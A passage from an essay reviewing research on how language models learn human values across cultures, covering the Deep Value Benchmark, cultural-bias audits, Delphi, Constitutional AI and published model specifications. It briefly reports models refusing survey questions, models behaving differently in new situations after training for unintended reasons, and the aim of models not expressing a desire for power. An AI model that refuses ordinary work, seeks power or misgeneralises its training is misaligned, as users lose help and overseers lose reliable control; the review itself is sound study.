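Of these datasets, Community Alignment is the most promising for estimating shared values, because its annotators each made many choices and often judged the same prompts. A hierarchical model could estimate the weights that individuals and countries give to features such as warmth or respect for tradition, and the weights shared across countries. But with only five countries, the estimate of how much a sixth country's weights might differ would be very uncertain. Estimating the weight of a value would also require some candidate answers that lack it.

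PLURAL covers more countries, but a researcher studying which values those countries share would do better to analyse the original survey, whose answers come directly from people in 92 countries. Those answers would still need checks for measurement invariance. PLURAL turns each person's answers into about 200 synthetic comparisons, which add no information about that person.

The synthetic data would be more useful for testing whether a language model can learn something that carries over to a new culture. Agarwal and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same country. They could instead train a model on 19 countries and test it on the twentieth. The average of the 19 would be a better baseline than the original model, which may start so far from the world average that almost any varied data would move it closer.

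## Tests of what language models take from preferences

A language model trained on people's comparisons might learn the value behind their choices, or only a feature that usually accompanies it. If the kind answers in a dataset are also the formal ones, a model that has learned to be formal fits the data as well as one that has learned to be kind. The two models behave differently only when somebody needs a kind answer in informal language.

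### Breaking the link between a value and a style

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) constructed such cases for *Deep Value Benchmark*. In one, a user choosing AI agents for legal work always picks an agent that tries to avoid causing harm and reports back often over one that corrects past errors and reports back rarely. A language model reads several of these choices, then predicts whether the user will pick an agent that avoids harm but reports rarely or one that corrects errors but reports often. If it predicts the harm-avoiding agent, it has followed the value rather than the reporting style.

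The researchers used 11 values, including honesty, justice and respect for tradition, and 20 pairs of opposite styles that American crowdworkers had judged to be shallow preferences. They sampled 400 combinations of values, styles and settings. They tested each combination with 5, 20 and 40 examples and asked ten questions each time, for a total of 12,000 questions per model. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the value.

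| Model | Standard question | Told to follow the user's values | Told to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 44% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 30% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 36% | 30% |

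On the standard question, the models followed the user's value rather than the style 30% of the time on average. Guessing would have given 50%, so they clearly favoured the style. Larger models did no better, and in three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller one followed the value more often. Explicitly telling the models to follow the user's underlying values raised the average only to 33%. Having them reason first lowered it to 25%, perhaps because their written reasons often mentioned the style.

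### Why following the value should count as correct

The examples fit both explanations equally well. Suppose that avoiding harm adds v to a user's liking for an agent and frequent reports add s. In the examples, the preferred agent has both advantages, so the user's choices depend on v + s. In the test question, each agent has one of the advantages, so the choice depends on v − s. Under the usual formula for choices, a user with v = 3 and s = 1 and a user with v = 1 and s = 3 would both pick the preferred agent 98% of the time in the examples. In the test, the first user would pick the harm-avoiding agent 88% of the time and the second 12% of the time.

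More examples improve the estimate of v + s but give no information about v − s. This identifiability problem would explain why the models followed the value equally often after 5 examples and after 40. Their answers must come mostly from prior assumptions about people. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept this reading and describe the benchmark as a test of those assumptions.

Ashkinaze and colleagues still think that a model should favour the value. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, they describe deep values as what people want to want when they reflect, and shallow preferences as what people merely happen to want. This is a good reason for an assistant to act on the value. But the models had to predict what the user would choose, and a busy lawyer may care more about how often an agent interrupts than about whether it prevents errors or corrects them. Ashkinaze and colleagues concede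 that values don't always guide choices and that the choice matching the value is not always the reasonable prediction. They also didn't test people on the main task. If people who saw the same examples also followed the value only 30% of the time, the result would look much less like a failure specific to models.

The values can also be harder to notice than the styles. In the legal example, the agent that stands for correcting past errors looks for "potential" errors in the test question, which sounds a lot like preventing harm. Its style, how often it reports, is much easier to notice.

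In an exploratory analysis, the models were less likely to follow values that they rated as widely held, with the odds falling by about 14% for each extra point of popularity on a ten-point scale. They followed tradition 51% of the time, the highest rate for any value. Giving less weight to popular values may be sensible, since learning that somebody favours honesty does little to distinguish them from other people. But a system that looks for what distinguishes each user would tend to overlook what all users have in common.

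### Recognising a value and inferring it

In a separate task, the researchers told models which of two values a user preferred and asked which agent the user would choose. The models picked the agent that fitted the value 95% of the time, compared with 91% for people. The models can therefore recognise these values in a description. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the models' difficulty is in inferring a user's values from their choices.

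The comparison between the two tasks is limited because in the easier one the models had no information about the user's taste in style, so no style preference conflicted with the value. A model could also infer the value correctly and still predict that style would matter more. Or it could treat frequent reports as an expression of a value such as openness, which would explain why the explicit instruction helped so little. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could show the models the examples and then ask them to name the user's values. They could also state both the value and the style preference in words and test cases where the two conflict.

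A learner's inferences depend on which things it treats as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using simulated learners and 50 actions that people had scored for morality. Each learner had a fixed measure of how similar any two actions were. It repeatedly chose one of ten actions, received a reward based on people's scores, and used the similarities to estimate the rewards of other actions. Learners whose similarity measures were closer to human judgements took fewer harmful actions and generalised better to actions they had not tried. By the same reasoning, a model will carry the style over to a new case if it groups agents by how often they report, and the value if it groups them by whom they might hurt.

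The benchmark also tests only learning from examples in a prompt, which doesn't change the model. Developers usually train on comparisons, and training may have different effects. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on one value at a time, using 4,000 existing comparisons for each of 49 values. They then tested each trained model in scenarios where two values conflicted. Training consistently moved the models toward the intended value, so comparisons can teach a value when researchers select them for that purpose. But the researchers did not separate values from styles, so the models may have learned some of both.

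Training on one value also changed how the models treated other values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activity when they applied the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45 out of an achievable maximum of about 0.89. Liu and colleagues had hoped to train on 66 values but dropped 17 because public preference datasets contained too few suitable comparisons.

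Nobody seems to have published Deep Value Benchmark results for models released in 2026. The nine models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The comparisons between small and large models are a poor guide to whether they do, because newer models also differ in training.

### Can many cultures break the link?

Cross-cultural data could help separate a disposition, such as kindness, from a style, such as formality, because customs of style vary between societies while a disposition may not. Kind answers might usually be formal in one society and informal in another, with people in both choosing the kind ones. A general taste for formality could not then explain both sets of choices. If v is the weight on kindness and s the weight on formality, the choices might give v + s = 4 in the first society and v − s = 2 in the second, so v = 3 and s = 1.

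This solution assumes that people in both societies like formality equally, which is doubtful if style is a matter of custom. If s can differ between them, the same choices fit v = 0 in both, with s = 4 in one society and s = −2 in the other. Nobody would care about kindness, and each society would just prefer its own way of speaking. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need comparisons that go against local custom. Where kind answers are usually formal, they could offer a kind, informal answer and an unkind, formal one. People with v = 3 and s = 1 would choose the kind answer 88% of the time, compared with 2% for people with v = 0 and s = 4.

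Adding societies would still be useful, because researchers cannot list every feature that accompanies kindness, and a feature that accompanies it in one society is less likely to accompany it in thirty. But some features could accompany it everywhere. If kind answers are longer in every language, adding societies will not show whether people want kindness or length.

No published study appears to have tested whether training on preferences from many cultures makes models more likely to follow the value rather than the style of an answer. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on preferences about formality, conciseness and other aspects of style, but it leaves out cultural context and uses only English. Researchers could test the question directly by training one reward model on comparisons from a single society and another on the same total number of comparisons from ten societies. They would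 then test both models in an eleventh society, using pairs of answers that break the usual link between value and style.

Researchers would also have to ask people in each society what counts as style. All the crowdworkers who judged the styles for the Deep Value Benchmark lived in the United States. One candidate style was formal or informal address, but where using somebody's first name is disrespectful, a preference for titles may express a value.

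### Default answers and knowledge of other countries

Researchers have also measured which values models express without any examples of a user's choices. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Henrich and three colleagues compared GPT's answers with those of people in the World Values Survey. The greater a country's measured cultural distance from the United States, the less GPT's answers agreed with those of its people.

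Language models still lean Western. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave ten survey questions to 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused too many questions to be compared with the rest. The other ten all fell on the side of the cultural map that favours self-expression over economic and physical security.

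However, a model's default answers are different from its estimates of how other people would answer. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer survey questions. The models' estimates were generally close to each country's most recent survey results. They were worse at describing change. Their estimates tended to be several years out of date, and they underestimated how far values had moved and rarely reproduced reversals.

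Some of this knowledge can be found in the models' internal representations. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared models' representations of 43 countries with World Values Survey results. Countries with similar survey answers tended to have similar representations, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.54 depending on the model and layer. Geographic distance alone gave a correlation of 0.25 with the survey, and the link between representations and survey answers remained among countries that were equally far apart and in the same region.

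Held-out culture tests are hard to interpret because pretraining data includes text about the held-out culture. A researcher can leave Japan out of the comparisons used for fine-tuning, but the model was already pretrained on a great deal of text about Japan. If it then predicts Japanese choices well, it may be using what it learned about Japanese norms in pretraining instead of a disposition it learned from the other countries' comparisons. The researcher would at least need to compare it with the same model before fine-tuning, and to test both without naming the country.

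### Scores that move with the wording

Nguyen and Ahmad also varied the instructions while keeping the survey questions the same. A friendly or combative tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the cultural map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but hardly moved Qwen2.5-3B.

For each model and question, the study added the variation from repeating the question to the variation from rewording it, then divided the sum by the spread between the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so in those cases the noise was larger than the differences between models. A ratio can be high because a model is erratic or because all the models give similar answers. The high ratios therefore don't undermine the finding that the models lean the same way, but they do make claims about which model is closest to which country unreliable. Most of the models were also small,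 with at most 8 billion parameters.

How researchers ask the question probably matters too. Nguyen and Ahmad told models to answer as a human being, while Daryani and colleagues asked them to estimate what percentage of a population would give each answer. Daryani and colleagues cite a study in which such estimates barely changed when researchers reworded the prompt. What a model knows about a country may be more stable than the opinions it gives when the prompt doesn't specify whose opinions to give.

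Placing a question within a realistic task can change a model's answer more than rewording the question does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, make over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. They asked each question directly and as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. On subjective questions, such as which country has cooler people, all five models favoured richer countries more when asked directly than they did on average across the tasks. An audit that only asks questions directly would therefore exaggerate this bias.

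### Do models show equal concern?

A model that had learned impartial sympathy should care equally about people wherever they live. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether to accept a payment for a one-hour delay to a user's appointment. They varied the payment from $1 to $25 and otherwise changed only the user's country. For each of 193 countries, they estimated the payment at which a model switched from refusing to accepting. These are the averages for two continents across three versions of the prompt.

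| Model | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 |

Every model required the most for Europeans, and four of the five required the least for Africans. The amounts depend on the prompt. With one version, Mistral Large 3 gave the maximum of $25 for every country.

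Unequal prices do not by themselves show unequal concern. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, average income accounted for more than 80% of the variation in their prices between countries. If an hour's wait is as bad for everybody as losing a twentieth of a day's income, somebody who earns $100 a day should accept $5 for it, and somebody who earns $10 should accept 50 cents. An assistant that held out for $5 for the poorer user would turn down offers that user would welcome. But if a company used the models' prices to compensate customers for delays, Africans would receive less for the same wait. He and colleagues take no position on which treatment is fair. A clearer test of concern would leave out money and ask the model which of two users should wait.

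Trhlik and colleagues come closer to such a test, because they also had models choose between outcomes that included saving lives in different regions. They used these choices to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another. Exchange rates between outcomes typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 from one task to another. A model with equal concern would value a life the same in every region, whether it was writing a news article or a school essay. The figure covers many kinds of outcome, so the shift for lives alone may be smaller, but it gives little reason to think that the models hold a stable principle of equality.

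These experiments also share a flaw with the Moral Machine, since they made the models pick one side. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* has the same limitation. It ranks prominent people by asking models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, questions such as "Who do you care about more?" It discards refusals, so a model that declined to rank anybody because it cared about everyone equally would drop out of the results. Adding "equally" as a third answer would show whether models choose it when they can, as most people did when Bigman and Gray offered them equal treatment.

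## Learning dispositions compared with following explicit rules

A developer who wants a language model to care equally about people everywhere can write this down and train the model to follow it, rather than relying on the model to infer it from people's choices. AI companies now publish long documents of this kind, and most combine firm rules with descriptions of good judgement.

### What a written rule can do

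OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public specification for its models, argues for writing rules down. People can then tell whether an odd answer is a bug or a policy, they have something definite to criticise, and the company has to edit the text to change a rule. If a model's only instruction were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide which requests to refuse, and nobody could debate what the rule should be. OpenAI argues that smarter models won't remove this problem, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another.

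A rule can also forbid something that most people accept, or that would bring a large benefit. If a reward function subtracts 10 points for taking a bribe, a benefit worth 11 points makes the bribe worthwhile, whereas a prohibition rules it out whatever the benefit. But it may be hard to build a prohibition into a system that learns by maximising a score. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that the most promising methods require somebody to specify the constraints completely in advance, and even then the system tends to satisfy them only approximately.

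### What a disposition can do

Wilson describes a queue for theatre tickets. People resent somebody who cuts in, even though one more person hardly affects their chances of a seat. But they would probably let him in if he had waited all night and only left to get coffee. They would also let in his five companions, more reluctantly, if those companions had waited too.

A rule against cutting in would keep all six out. Its author could add an exception for coffee, but would then need others for phone calls and lost children. It would be easier to state the reason for the rule, that people who arrive earlier have a stronger claim, and let people apply it. Someone with a disposition to be fair can do this in situations the author never imagined. OpenAI partly agrees. It doesn't expect explicit rules to capture everything that matters, and says trust in more autonomous systems will increasingly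 depend on skills and dispositions, such as avoiding unpleasant surprises.

### A gift to an official

In an invented example, a trader brings a basket of fruit to a district official. In one town, visitors take food to any host, the trader has no business with the official, and the official shares the fruit with the whole office. In another town, the trader is one of ten equally deserving applicants for three market permits, and he hands over the basket in private. If the basket secures him a permit, each of the other nine applicants has about a 22% chance of getting one, instead of the 30% chance a fair lottery would give.

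The table compares two rules with the judgement of somebody who wants officials to treat applicants impartially.

| What the official is offered | "Accept no gifts" | "Accept no gift worth over $20" | Impartiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $25 basket for the whole office, with no decision pending | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| A $15 basket in private, with a permit pending | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
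| A job for his son, with a permit pending | Unclear | Unclear | Refuse |

A better rule would be "Accept no benefit from anyone whose case you may decide." This rule gets all three cases right, but only because its author understood how bribery harms the other applicants. It would also forbid the basket given as a courtesy in a town so small that the official may one day decide everybody's case.

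Impartiality has weaknesses too. The official may wrongly believe that fruit doesn't influence him. An auditor can check whether he took the basket but not whether he remained impartial. His other dispositions may also help the briber. Wilson counts reciprocity as part of fairness, and a briber relies on the official's feeling that he ought to return a favour. A machine that had learned reciprocity without impartiality might therefore be easier to bribe than one with no sense of fairness.

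Cross-cultural data may not reveal whether a society's gifts to officials are courtesies or bribes. In both cases, records of people's choices will show nearly everyone bringing the official something, though applicants who have to pay may hate the custom. Researchers could tell the difference by asking what happens to applicants who bring nothing. A company could also forbid its model to help with bribes anywhere, even where most people pay them.

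### Inferring a rule from a few examples

People learn many rules without reading them. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), the philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues explain how a few examples can be enough. If a learner hears about n violations, chosen at random from everything a rule forbids, then

P(examples | rule) = (1/size of the rule)^n

A rule's size is the number of cases it forbids. Suppose a new official hears about three colleagues who were punished for accepting gifts, all from people with applications pending. "Accept no gifts" might forbid 100 kinds of gift, and "accept no gifts while a decision is pending" only 20 of them. Each example is five times as probable under the narrower rule, so the three together are 125 times as probable. Even if the official had thought the broader rule ten times as likely beforehand, he should now give the narrower one a probability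 of about 93%.

Nichols and colleagues use this to explain why people distinguish between doing harm and letting it happen. A rule against doing something is narrower than a rule against both doing and allowing it, and the wrongs children hear about mostly involve someone doing harm rather than allowing it. In experiments, adults who learned unfamiliar rules from examples also favoured the narrower rule when it fitted the examples.

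The inference is sound only if the assumption about how the examples were chosen is correct. If the authorities punished only officials who decide permits, the three cases would look the same under either rule, and the new official should not change his mind. The same problem arises when a machine learns from examples selected by a company or a court.

A learner also has to decide what to do when no known rule applies. Nichols and Gerald Gaus found that people who had learned prohibitions tended to assume anything else was allowed, while people who had learned permissions tended to assume anything else was forbidden. Two officials, one taught prohibitions and the other permissions, could therefore behave identically in every familiar case but disagree about an unfamiliar one.

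### Rules that nobody has stated

Wilson compares moral development to language, since children seem prepared to learn both, but he denies that people intuitively know moral rules. The legal scholar and philosopher John Mikhail takes the comparison much further. His theory of *universal moral grammar* builds on the linguist Noam Chomsky's idea that speakers follow grammatical rules they cannot state. Mikhail argues that people unconsciously break an action down into its ends, means and side effects, then apply rules to the result. One rule prohibits intentional killing, and another prohibits *battery*, or harmful contact without consent. A third, the *principle of double effect*, can permit harm as a side effect of achieving a greater good but not as the means to it.

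Mikhail's evidence includes how quickly and similarly people answer trolley problems, and how much difficulty they have justifying their answers. He also argues that children see too few examples to learn such subtle distinctions without innate help. Nichols and colleagues weaken this argument by showing how much a learner can infer from a few examples, although the learner must already be able to represent the competing rules.

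The cross-cultural evidence gives the theory some support. In the 42-country trolley study, support for the sacrifice fell slightly when the victim's body had to stop the trolley, as double effect predicts, but much further when somebody had to push the victim. Double effect doesn't explain the larger drop, because the victim is used as a means in both cases. The rule against battery might explain it, but so might sympathy for somebody within reach.

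If Mikhail is right, part of what cultures share has the form of a rule, though not an explicit one in the sense used here, because nobody states it to the child. Researchers might one day put it into words and give it to a machine. On Wilson's view, they would find no such rule, only sentiments that each community turns into its own rules.

### Delphi and its crowd

In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system that answered moral questions. It was trained on about 1.7 million examples of ordinary people's judgements, some of them from the ETHICS dataset. The psychologist Joseph Austerweil tested it by asking whether he should kill one person to save others (The Japan Times, 2021). Delphi's answer was no for saving one person, yes for saving 100, and no for saving 101.

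No plausible moral rule gives these answers, which suggests that Delphi was sometimes responding to the wording of a question instead of its moral content. Users also found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could turn condemnation into approval. Delphi is old, so these particular errors are a poor guide to what current models do.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, examined whether Delphi had learned consistent higher-level principles. They gave it standard morality questionnaires and found that, despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to resemble the values of the demographic groups that supplied its training judgements. Delphi had therefore learned something more general than a list of verdicts, though what it learned reflected a particular population.

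*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the research, describes Delphi as a system for predicting the judgements of people in the United States. The researchers acknowledge Delphi's biases and limited awareness of other cultures. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, they argue for a hybrid that combines stated principles with judgements learned from people, and they demonstrate a version of it. Each part can expose errors in the other. A principle that saving more lives never makes a sacrifice worse would have caught the mistake about 101 people. Applied alone, the same principle would justify pushing the man off the footbridge, which learned judgements could flag as an error. Someone still has to decide which should take priority when principles and learned judgements conflict.

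### Training on a list of principles

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested a different approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model answered harmful requests, then criticised and rewrote its answers according to a written list of principles. The researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers according to the same principles, and these comparisons replaced human judgements of harmlessness in further training. The researchers still used human comparisons to train the model to be helpful. They report that the resulting model was less harmful and less evasive than models trained on human feedback about harm.

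Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic later tested how long the list of principles needs to be. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), they used a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised from it well enough to avoid expressing a desire for power, although the principle didn't mention power. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms. The general principle probably worked because the models had already learned from text what people consider good for humanity. That learning may favour some cultures' ideas over others'.

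In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and explains many of the rules it does include. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to create biological weapons that could cause mass casualties, because it considers predictability in those cases worth the risk that a rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. Anthropic also worries that narrow rules could affect a model's character. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

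OpenAI's approach differs mainly in whose goals the model should pursue. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal and doesn't want its models to pursue it autonomously. Instead, it wants them to follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A few hard rules override everyone's requests, while most other policies are defaults that people can change. For example, if a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

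Both approaches face the problem of generalisation. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Reading a written rule doesn't show people what the model learned from it. Researchers still have to test the model on cases that distinguish the intended rule from others it might have learned, such as a cheap bribe and an expensive courtesy.

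### Revising the rules with public input

Preference data can also help people write rules. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the company's specification, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

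If the 80% refers to pairs of answers, the agreement is substantial, because guessing would give 50%. But the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI concedes probably influenced how it applied the specification. Running the same model without the specification would show how much of the agreement came from the written rules.

The researchers turned disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed new wording, and kept proposals that improved agreement with participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The automatic method can handle far more data, but it missed some subtleties, including one about indirect signs of suicidal intent. Neither method included asking participants whether the final wording expressed what they meant. A later OpenAI post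 analyses the criteria participants used and how they rated those criteria, which may reflect their reasons more closely than rankings do.

OpenAI did not adopt all of the majority's preferences. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), many participants wanted models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass political targeting. It clarified that models could write political content for a broad audience, and it postponed a decision on erotica for adults. The participants had judged single conversations, in which they could not see the effect of a million tailored messages. The refusal may therefore be sensible, but it also shows that OpenAI had the final say.

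The study also provides little evidence about what cultures share. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. The researchers looked for preferences shared across the whole group and left cultural disagreement for later work. An 80% average could hide much lower agreement in countries with few participants.

### No common test

No published study appears to have compared explicit rules with dispositions learned from cross-cultural data on the same test. The Constitutional AI experiments come closest, since they compare written principles with human feedback, but that feedback was not collected to represent different cultures. Most existing tests are also poorly suited to the comparison. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly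 on whether models match human judgements in carefully selected scenarios. Such evaluations favour systems trained on similar judgements and penalise rules that correctly forbid something most people accept.

To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would train three identical copies of one model, the first on written rules, the second on choices from many societies, and the third on both. They would then test all three on the same unfamiliar cases from a society left out of the training data, including courteous gifts, disguised bribes and bribes that local people tolerate. They should score agreement with local people separately from consistency after rewording or attempts at persuasion. They would also have to justify separately any claim that a model was right to disagree with local people.

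### Why being shared is not enough

The data alone can't provide that justification, since people's shared dispositions may include favouring their own group. Soames quotes Wilson, who compares morality to gravity, with a pull that weakens with the square of the distance. Taken literally, this comparison means that someone twice as far away would receive a quarter of the concern.

Wilson traces the idea that everyone deserves fair treatment partly to changes in European families. As Soames summarises the argument, marriage by consent and smaller households weakened clans, and individual property rights later encouraged people to think of each person as having claims of their own. If this is right, a system that kept only the values all societies share would discard universal fair treatment as a local norm.

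Wilson calls sentiments an "incomplete and partial guide to action" and says that moral reasoning must extend them beyond tribe, village and race. But his book gives little guidance on choosing between conflicting dispositions, so an engineer would still need to know how much weight to give a stranger's interests. According to the review in First Things, Wilson thinks good character requires a "balance" that is more an aesthetic matter than a philosophical one.

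The philosopher Peter Singer gives reason a larger role. In *Is there a universal moral sense?* (1995), he agrees that sympathy and a sense of fairness are universal, and adds that our closest nonhuman relatives have them too. But he finds the idea of a "moral sense" vague, and thinks the tendency to extend morality to everyone is as likely to come from our capacity to reason as from our sentiments. For instance, if hunger in my village matters because hunger hurts, consistency seems to require that hunger in the next village matters too.

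But people can also restore consistency by deciding that their neighbours' hunger matters because those people are neighbours. Reasoning also depends on some existing concern. Soames imagines a rational being who cares only about himself, and who could understand that an action would harm others without seeing this as a reason to avoid it. Soames replies that morality only has to bind normal human beings, whose attachments do give them such reasons. Yet it is still hard to explain, on Wilson's account, why someone whose own attachments and interests don't extend to strangers ought to recognise obligations to them, even if humanity may benefit when everyone does.

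### Principles acceptable to different moralities

Gabriel argues that a machine cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices and beliefs, because these may be mistaken. Whoever assembles the data must already decide, for example, whether to include the behaviour of people who are plainly unethical. He looks for a fair way to choose principles rather than trying to identify the one true moral theory. Even somebody who had found that theory probably could not convince everyone else, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on them.

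One possibility is an *overlapping consensus*, in which people accept the same principles for different religious or philosophical reasons. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the documents differed on what these principles required. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Agreement on the word "fairness" could hide a dispute over whether shares should be equal or proportional, just as a single questionnaire score can.

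Rawls's *veil of ignorance* deals more directly with favouritism. People imagine choosing principles without knowing who they are or what they believe. They would then have no reason to favour one group, since they might belong to another. Gabriel suggests that they would choose safety and perhaps human control, and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off. He concedes that they would probably choose different principles for a personal assistant and a public service. Wilson objects to the exercise because nobody is that ignorant of their own life. A defender can reply that judges also try to ignore who is related to them, and that trying makes them better judges.

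Voting would avoid guessing what imaginary people would choose, but it can fail to produce a stable answer. Suppose three equally large groups rank principles for dividing a harvest. The first prefers need, then equality, then contribution. The second prefers equality, then contribution, then need. The third prefers contribution, then need, then equality. Two thirds of people prefer need to equality, two thirds prefer equality to contribution, and two thirds prefer contribution to need. Gabriel mentions more general theorems showing that every method of combining rankings violates at least one mild, reasonable condition. He still thinks democratic debate could give principles legitimacy, though people would have to agree on who gets a vote. A majority could also vote to favour itself.

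### Human rights as a basis

Human rights are Gabriel's main candidate for an overlapping consensus. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues develop the proposal in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022). They point to support for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, and to people who have claimed these rights for themselves, from indigenous movements to the Arab Spring. The committee that drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 included representatives of China, Chile, India, Lebanon and the Soviet Union as well as Western powers.

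Critics object that moral norms vary and that Western governments have used human rights to serve their own interests. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that this has happened, but reply that people in the Global South helped build the system of rights and have also used it against colonial rule and authoritarian governments. This is a good answer to the charge that human rights belong only to the West. It doesn't show that everybody accepts them, and a government's signature on a human rights treaty is weak evidence of what its citizens feel.

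Other critics object that rights leave out collective goods, the distribution of wealth, and animals. Prabhakaran and colleagues agree that other things matter and claim only that respecting human rights is necessary for ethical AI. That makes their proposal easier to accept but less useful as a complete guide. Gabriel describes a related trade-off: rights against being harmed have wide support but leave many decisions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat people, so someone has to work out what these rights require of a machine.

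The Universal Declaration of Human Rights settles part of the gift example. It entitles everyone to equality before the law and to its equal protection. An official who gives permits only to people who pay him denies this to other applicants, however common the practice is. The Declaration gives no reason to refuse a basket of fruit that brings the giver no favor in return, so each town can keep its own customs about visitors.
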